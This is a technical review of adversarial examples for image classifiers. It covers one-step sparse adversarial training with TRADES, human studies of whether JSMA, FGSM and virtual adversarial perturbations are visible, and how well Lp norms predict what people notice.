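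Sparse attacks also make the training loss uneven. After a small update to the weights, the most damaging set of pixels may be completely different, which abruptly changes the gradient for the next update. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this change that includes a term proportional to the distance between the old and new worst-case perturbations. Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image can be at most 3.5 apart in L2 distance under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, but almost 27 apart with the 120 pixels allowed in sparse training. They also found that the loss was more sharply curved under the sparse limit than under the others, even when the attack could change only one pixel.

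Replacing the hard label, which gives one class a probability of 1, with a soft label that spreads some probability over the others makes the loss smoother. So does mixing the loss on the altered image with the loss on the clean one. TRADES does both, and its soft label for the altered image is the model's output on the clean image, as in virtual adversarial training. Zhong and colleagues also tried soft labels averaged from the network's earlier predictions, and random noise added to the training images.

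The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack for networks trained with one attack step.

| Training loss | On its own | With averaged labels and noise |
|---|---|---|
| loss on altered images only | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| mixture of clean and altered images | 2.6% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack maximises cross-entropy | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack maximises KL divergence | 55.4% | 62.6% |

Soft labels matter more than the mixture, which barely helps on its own. In the plain TRADES version, choosing the pixels by KL divergence instead of cross-entropy adds 24 points. KL divergence, the label-free objective of the virtual adversarial perturbation, seems to find better training examples in a single step. The advantage disappears once training includes the averaged labels and noise.

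The best one-step network reaches 63.0%, slightly above the original 20-step TRADES network and within 2.5 points of a 20-step network with the same additions. It trained in 50 minutes instead of more than five hours, but its accuracy on clean images is 82.5%, compared with 89.8% for the original 20-step network.

Smoothing may also make the gradient less misleading. On the original 20-step TRADES network, accuracy was about 20 points higher under Sparse-PGD than under Sparse-RS. On the best one-step network, the difference was only about two points. The 63.0% could still be a little too high, since GRS lowered the original 20-step network's accuracy by another three points and the GRS paper did not test the one-step networks.

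## What people notice in the altered images

A person may notice at once that an image is altered and still easily recognise what it shows. Papers on adversarial examples often test either visibility or recognition and draw conclusions about the other. Visibility matters when a person inspects images before they reach the classifier. The definition of an adversarial example depends on recognition, because if an altered 3 looks like an 8 to everyone, classifying it as an 8 is correct.

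### Three perturbations of one digit

The table compares typical perturbations of a 784-pixel MNIST digit, ignoring clipping. The JSMA column assumes 32 changed pixels, the average for successful attacks in the original experiments. The virtual perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.0, the value that gave the best training results on MNIST.

| | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | JSMA | Virtual, ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
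| Pixels changed | up to 784 | about 32 | nearly all |
| Change per pixel | 0.25 | up to 1 | 0.07 (root mean square) |
| L2 size | up to 7.0 | up to 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1 size) | up to 196 | up to 32 | up to 56 |

FGSM covers the strokes and the background with an even, coarse grain. JSMA leaves about 96% of the pixels unchanged and adds isolated bright dots, most of them on the black background. The virtual perturbation looks like faint noise spread over the whole image, somewhat stronger where the model is more sensitive. It changes pixels by an average of about 18 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 64 for FGSM.

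JSMA's perturbation is the smallest of the three by L0 and L1 but the largest by L-infinity, and the virtual adversarial perturbation is the smallest by L2, so the norms alone don't show which is easiest to see. The three also aren't equally strong as attacks, because the virtual perturbation's size comes from training.

### What the online study of JSMA measured

Papernot and colleagues showed their images to 349 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

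For a baseline, 74 participants looked at 222 unaltered MNIST digits. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another 184 participants saw 1,707 images in which JSMA had turned varying numbers of pixels white. When the attack had changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), participants recognised 95% of the images as digits and named about 90% correctly. Above that level, they named only 71% correctly.

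The 71% is an average over all images with more than 14.29% of their pixels changed, up to 100%. It shows that heavy distortion makes digits hard to read, but not that recognition drops sharply at 112 pixels. Some images just above that limit may have been nearly as readable as those just below it.

A third experiment, with 203 participants and 5,355 images, varied θ, the amount by which the attack changes each chosen pixel. For values between −0.7 and +0.7, people named the digits about as well as unaltered ones. At the extremes, accuracy fell to 90.5% for θ = −1 and 90% for θ = +1. The main JSMA experiments used θ = +1, so they used the setting that was hardest on human readers. (The three groups add up to 461 people, so some presumably took part more than once.)

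These are good results for recognition. However, the paper also concludes that humans "cannot perceive" the perturbation from the fact that they still classify the images correctly. This doesn't follow. Nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered, and a white dot on a black background can be obvious without making a 4 any harder to read. The paper's remark that darkened pixels seem harder to detect than brightened ones is also an untested impression.

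The confusion also appears in later work. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites the study as evidence that the L0 norm approximates human visual perception well. It also converts the percentages into pixel counts for CIFAR-10, such as 146 pixels for 14.29%, although the participants saw only handwritten digits.

### How virtual adversarial examples look

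There is less evidence on virtual adversarial perturbations. Miyato and colleagues printed and described examples at several sizes in their 2017 paper, but did not test them on viewers.

CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation of length about 0.1 reportedly look almost identical to the originals. At a length of about 1, the object is still just identifiable, but any further change would make it unrecognisable. The length that gave the best validation accuracy left the images "on the verge of total corruption".

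These lengths are probably measured on whitened images, not in ordinary pixel brightness. Miyato and colleagues whitened the CIFAR-10 images before training, which removes the correlations between pixels and puts all patterns of variation on the same scale. In ordinary brightness, a change of L2 length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would move each by only about 0.018, or fewer than 5 levels out of 255, which is unlikely to ruin a picture. A short step in whitened units can be a large change in brightness, so these lengths aren't directly comparable with FGSM's ε or with the 2.0 used for MNIST.

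VAT is a training method, so its perturbations can be plainly visible as long as the object is still recognisable. When they are larger than the best size, VAT needlessly smooths the model's output over images that no longer look natural. Miyato and colleagues found that a network trained without VAT kept its original answer on these images much more often than one trained with it. They considered keeping the answer unnecessary and possibly harmful, since little was left in the image to justify it.

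An attacker has the opposite priorities. If a person might inspect the image, the attacker needs a perturbation from the faint end of this range. The perturbation size that works best in training is a poor guide to what people will miss.

### Whether a small norm preserves the content

If a norm can reliably indicate whether people will still recognize an image, every change below some size should leave the content intact. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, with 399 online participants and separate studies for L0, L2 and L-infinity. In each study, one group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial images, and a third saw images altered within the same size limit to mislead people as well as the network. The L0 study used MNIST digits, with JSMA generating the ordinary adversarial images.

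People correctly classified the digits designed to mislead them only 3% of the time when about 4% of the pixels were changed, roughly JSMA's average. The JSMA study had found about 90% accuracy with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed. Both results can hold because JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on a network, and most of those pixels happen not to form part of another digit. An L0 limit doesn't guarantee this. Sharif and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the usual L2 and L-infinity limits. Limiting the norm doesn't prevent an attack from being visible or misleading to people, but they stress that this doesn't mean earlier attacks were.

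In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues for L-infinity by looking for real MNIST digits of different classes that lie close together. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s.

| Pair | Pixels that differ | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 and a 7, closest by L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| a 7 and a 9, closest by L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |

JSMA may change up to 112 pixels, more than enough to turn this 3 into this 7. An L2 limit of 7, the length of an FGSM step at ε = 0.25, would also allow either conversion. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 rules out both, because each requires changing at least one pixel almost completely from black to white. Goodfellow adds that under L0, L1 and L2, some digits are closer to a member of another class than to a noisy copy of themselves.

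The argument suits high-contrast digits particularly well, and Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples. For instance, a few fully white pixels at the edge of an image violate any strict L-infinity limit but rarely stop anyone from reading the digit. An advantage of L2 is that it accounts for both the number of changes and their size, which L0 and L-infinity don't, but all three ignore where the changes are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see while barely changing the norm.

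All three norms can also be very large for changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues show this with two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, one of a dog and one of a horse, each slightly shifted or rotated. People see nearly the same picture as the original, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ, the L2 distance is at least 15.8, and at least one value changes by 0.87 or more. A defence that covers only small norms does not address such images, and a network may well misclassify them.

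### When people first notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured visibility directly. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, strengthened a change step by step with an arrow key, and stopped when they first noticed a difference. The changes included FGSM noise, PGD noise, scattered dots and rectangles of various sizes. The results include only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

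If a norm measured visibility, every kind of change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same size in that norm. Sen and colleagues rejected this for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Some of these norms fail badly on the panda image. Half of the participants had noticed FGSM noise by the time it changed the colour values by about 4 levels out of 255. When the change affected only 96 random pixels, the threshold was 31 levels. The table compares the two thresholds, treating the FGSM noise as exactly 4 levels everywhere.

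| Measure | 96 scattered pixels | FGSM noise | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed (L0) | 288 | 268,203 | 931 |
| L1 | 8,928 | about 1,070,000 | 120 |
| L2 | 526 | about 2,070 | 3.9 |
| L3 | 205 | about 258 | 1.3 |
| L-infinity | 31 | about 4 | 7.8 |

When people find the noise and the dots equally noticeable, the noise measures as much larger than the dots under L0 and L1, and as smaller under L-infinity. The L3 size, the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes, comes closest to people's judgments here, and it was also the best approximation across all of Sen and colleagues' data.

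Even the 3-norm is only a rough guide, and no other exponent can be exactly right. On the cat, changing the red value of 288 random pixels became noticeable at 62 levels, but changing 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at 37. People look at eyes, but any norm gives these two changes the same size at the same number of levels, wherever the pixels are. Colour matters too. On the panda, participants needed 57.5 levels to notice a change to the red values of 288 pixels, but only 31 to notice a change to all three colour values of 96 pixels, which is also 288 values.

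The famous panda example uses ε = 0.007, or about 1.8 levels, which is less than half the threshold at which a typical participant noticed FGSM noise on a panda. Another usual setting, ε = 0.25, is about 64 levels, sixteen times the threshold. Noise that strong would be glaring on a photograph and is presumably obvious on a digit too, even if the digit stays readable.

Image size also affects how visible noise of a given L2 length is. On the macaw image, participants noticed PGD noise at an L2 length of about 1,049 levels, or 4.1 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The virtual adversarial attack in CleverHans has a default length of 2.0, about half that, so its noise would probably go unnoticed on a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Spread over a 28-by-28 digit, the same length changes each colour value more than ten times as much.

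JSMA's full-strength dots would be easy to see on a photograph, since changes to 96 pixels, about a tenth of a percent of the image, were noticeable at an eighth of the full range. However, many participants failed to notice a change to a single colour value, even at 128 levels. The 3-norm of the MNIST perturbations is about 3.2 for JSMA, 2.3 for FGSM and 0.7 for the virtual method. This ranking seems plausible, but the 3-norm was fitted to three photographs and may not apply to digits.

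These thresholds come from attentive people who had just seen the original image and could look at it again. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably miss more. This may explain why *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that gradient-sign noise becomes visible at about 15, presumably on the same 255-level scale. That figure comes from inspecting sample images at different noise strengths.

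### Alternatives to the norms

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, looked for a better measure among those engineers use to judge compressed or noisy images. They applied six attacks, including FGSM, each at five strengths, to 12 ImageNet photographs. In a controlled laboratory, 18 people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the change from "imperceptible" to "very annoying".

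The average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and 0.98 with a measure called most apparent distortion. But Sen and colleagues rejected SSIM as a measure of when changes become noticeable.

Fezza and colleagues tested SSIM on attacks that all spread noise over the image, at strengths ranging from invisible to severe, so it could do well by distinguishing weak noise from strong. Sen and colleagues instead compared very different shapes of change, all at the threshold of visibility. Fezza and colleagues included no sparse attack, so their high correlations don't show that SSIM can compare JSMA's dots with FGSM's grain.

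*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) avoids choosing a formula by using people's preferences to guide the search for an adversarial image. The search needs only a few rounds, but a person must take part in each attack, so the method is hardly practical for testing a network on thousands of images.

### Hiding sparse changes

JSMA chooses pixels by their effect on the network and ignores their surroundings, although a dot stands out more on a plain background than in grass or fur. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) accounts for this with a distance that gives more weight to changes in uniform regions. Among the attacks it compares, JSMA has the largest distance, 80.34 on MNIST and 92.25 on CIFAR-10, and the paper's own attack has the smallest, 44.78 and 51.98. The paper's attack takes the same visual sensitivity into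 account, so its smaller distances are partly a result of its design. The distances are also calculated, not measured from what people saw.

Other sparse attacks use the same idea. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe attacks that limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. They also describe GreedyFool, which learns a map of regions where people are less sensitive to distortion. Some attacks allow larger changes where nearby pixels already vary more. These methods help little on MNIST, because its flat black background has no texture to hide the changes.

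Another approach is to make each dot fainter. *Lₚ-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) takes the view that L0 attacks are easy to see and L2 attacks disturb the whole image, so it tries to keep both sizes small. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks with a limit on L1, the total amount of change. Such attacks tend to concentrate the change on a few colour values, though the limit doesn't require it. They asked how much an attack loses when it can't make large changes to individual pixels.

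Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any one colour value without changing the L1 limit. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset that did not involve adversarial training, a cap of 32 levels or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. At the tightest cap that did so, the median attack kept 97% of its original success rate, and its largest change to a colour value shrank by 80%.

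To measure how widely an attack spreads its changes, they used the effective support

S = (Σ |δᵢ|)² / Σ δᵢ²

which equals k when an attack changes k values by equal amounts. It would be 32 for the JSMA perturbation in the first table and 784 for the FGSM one. On an ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same total change. The cap of 4 levels raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 and cut the median largest change from about 117 levels to 4.

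The cap must apply while the attack is searching for a perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues simply clipped finished perturbations at 16 levels, one attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the cap applied throughout. Clipping discards part of the change, while an attack that applies the cap during the search can move that part elsewhere. Results varied more for networks with adversarial training. Against two networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, one of the attacks couldn't keep 95% of its success under any cap tested.

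The capped ImageNet perturbations also scored better on LPIPS and DISTS, two image distances based on neural networks. For the attack with the 4-level cap, the median distances fell by 68% and 62%. Shirian and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that people can't see the changes. Judging by Sen and colleagues' thresholds, people might not see them. The ImageNet attacks had an L1 limit of 5,100 levels in total, so with no change above 4 levels, the L3 size can't exceed about 43. That is far below the 205 and 258 at which people noticed changes to the panda. Without the cap, it could reach about 690. However, the image sizes differ, and the L3 size only approximates what people notice.

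Many sparse attacks thus seem to produce large dots without needing to, at least against ordinary networks. JSMA can also work with fainter dots. In Wiyatno and Xu's test on CIFAR-10, limiting each change to 0.5 only moderately increased the number of changed features. Under a strict L0 limit, an attacker has no reason to make fainter changes to more features, because a faint change counts as much as a bright one.

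Duhme and colleagues varied the norm from L1 to L2 on nine network architectures and four datasets. They set the size limit separately for each attack so that every attack lowered accuracy to a third of its normal value. This matched the attacks in strength, which the studies with human participants did not do. They measured how unevenly each perturbation's changes were distributed, partly with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They also measured how smooth each perturbation was, mainly by checking how much blurring altered it.

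Perturbations became smoother as the exponent p rose from 1 to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1, where one might expect it, partly because the attack used at exactly 1 was a different algorithm. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise.

The study assumes, without testing any viewers, that sparse, smooth changes are harder to see, but Sen and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Under a limit on the 3-norm, the strongest small step changes each pixel in proportion to the square root of its gradient's absolute value, which spreads the change more evenly than an L2 step and less evenly than FGSM. If the 3-norm even roughly measures visibility, an attacker who wants to go unnoticed should usually avoid sparse changes.
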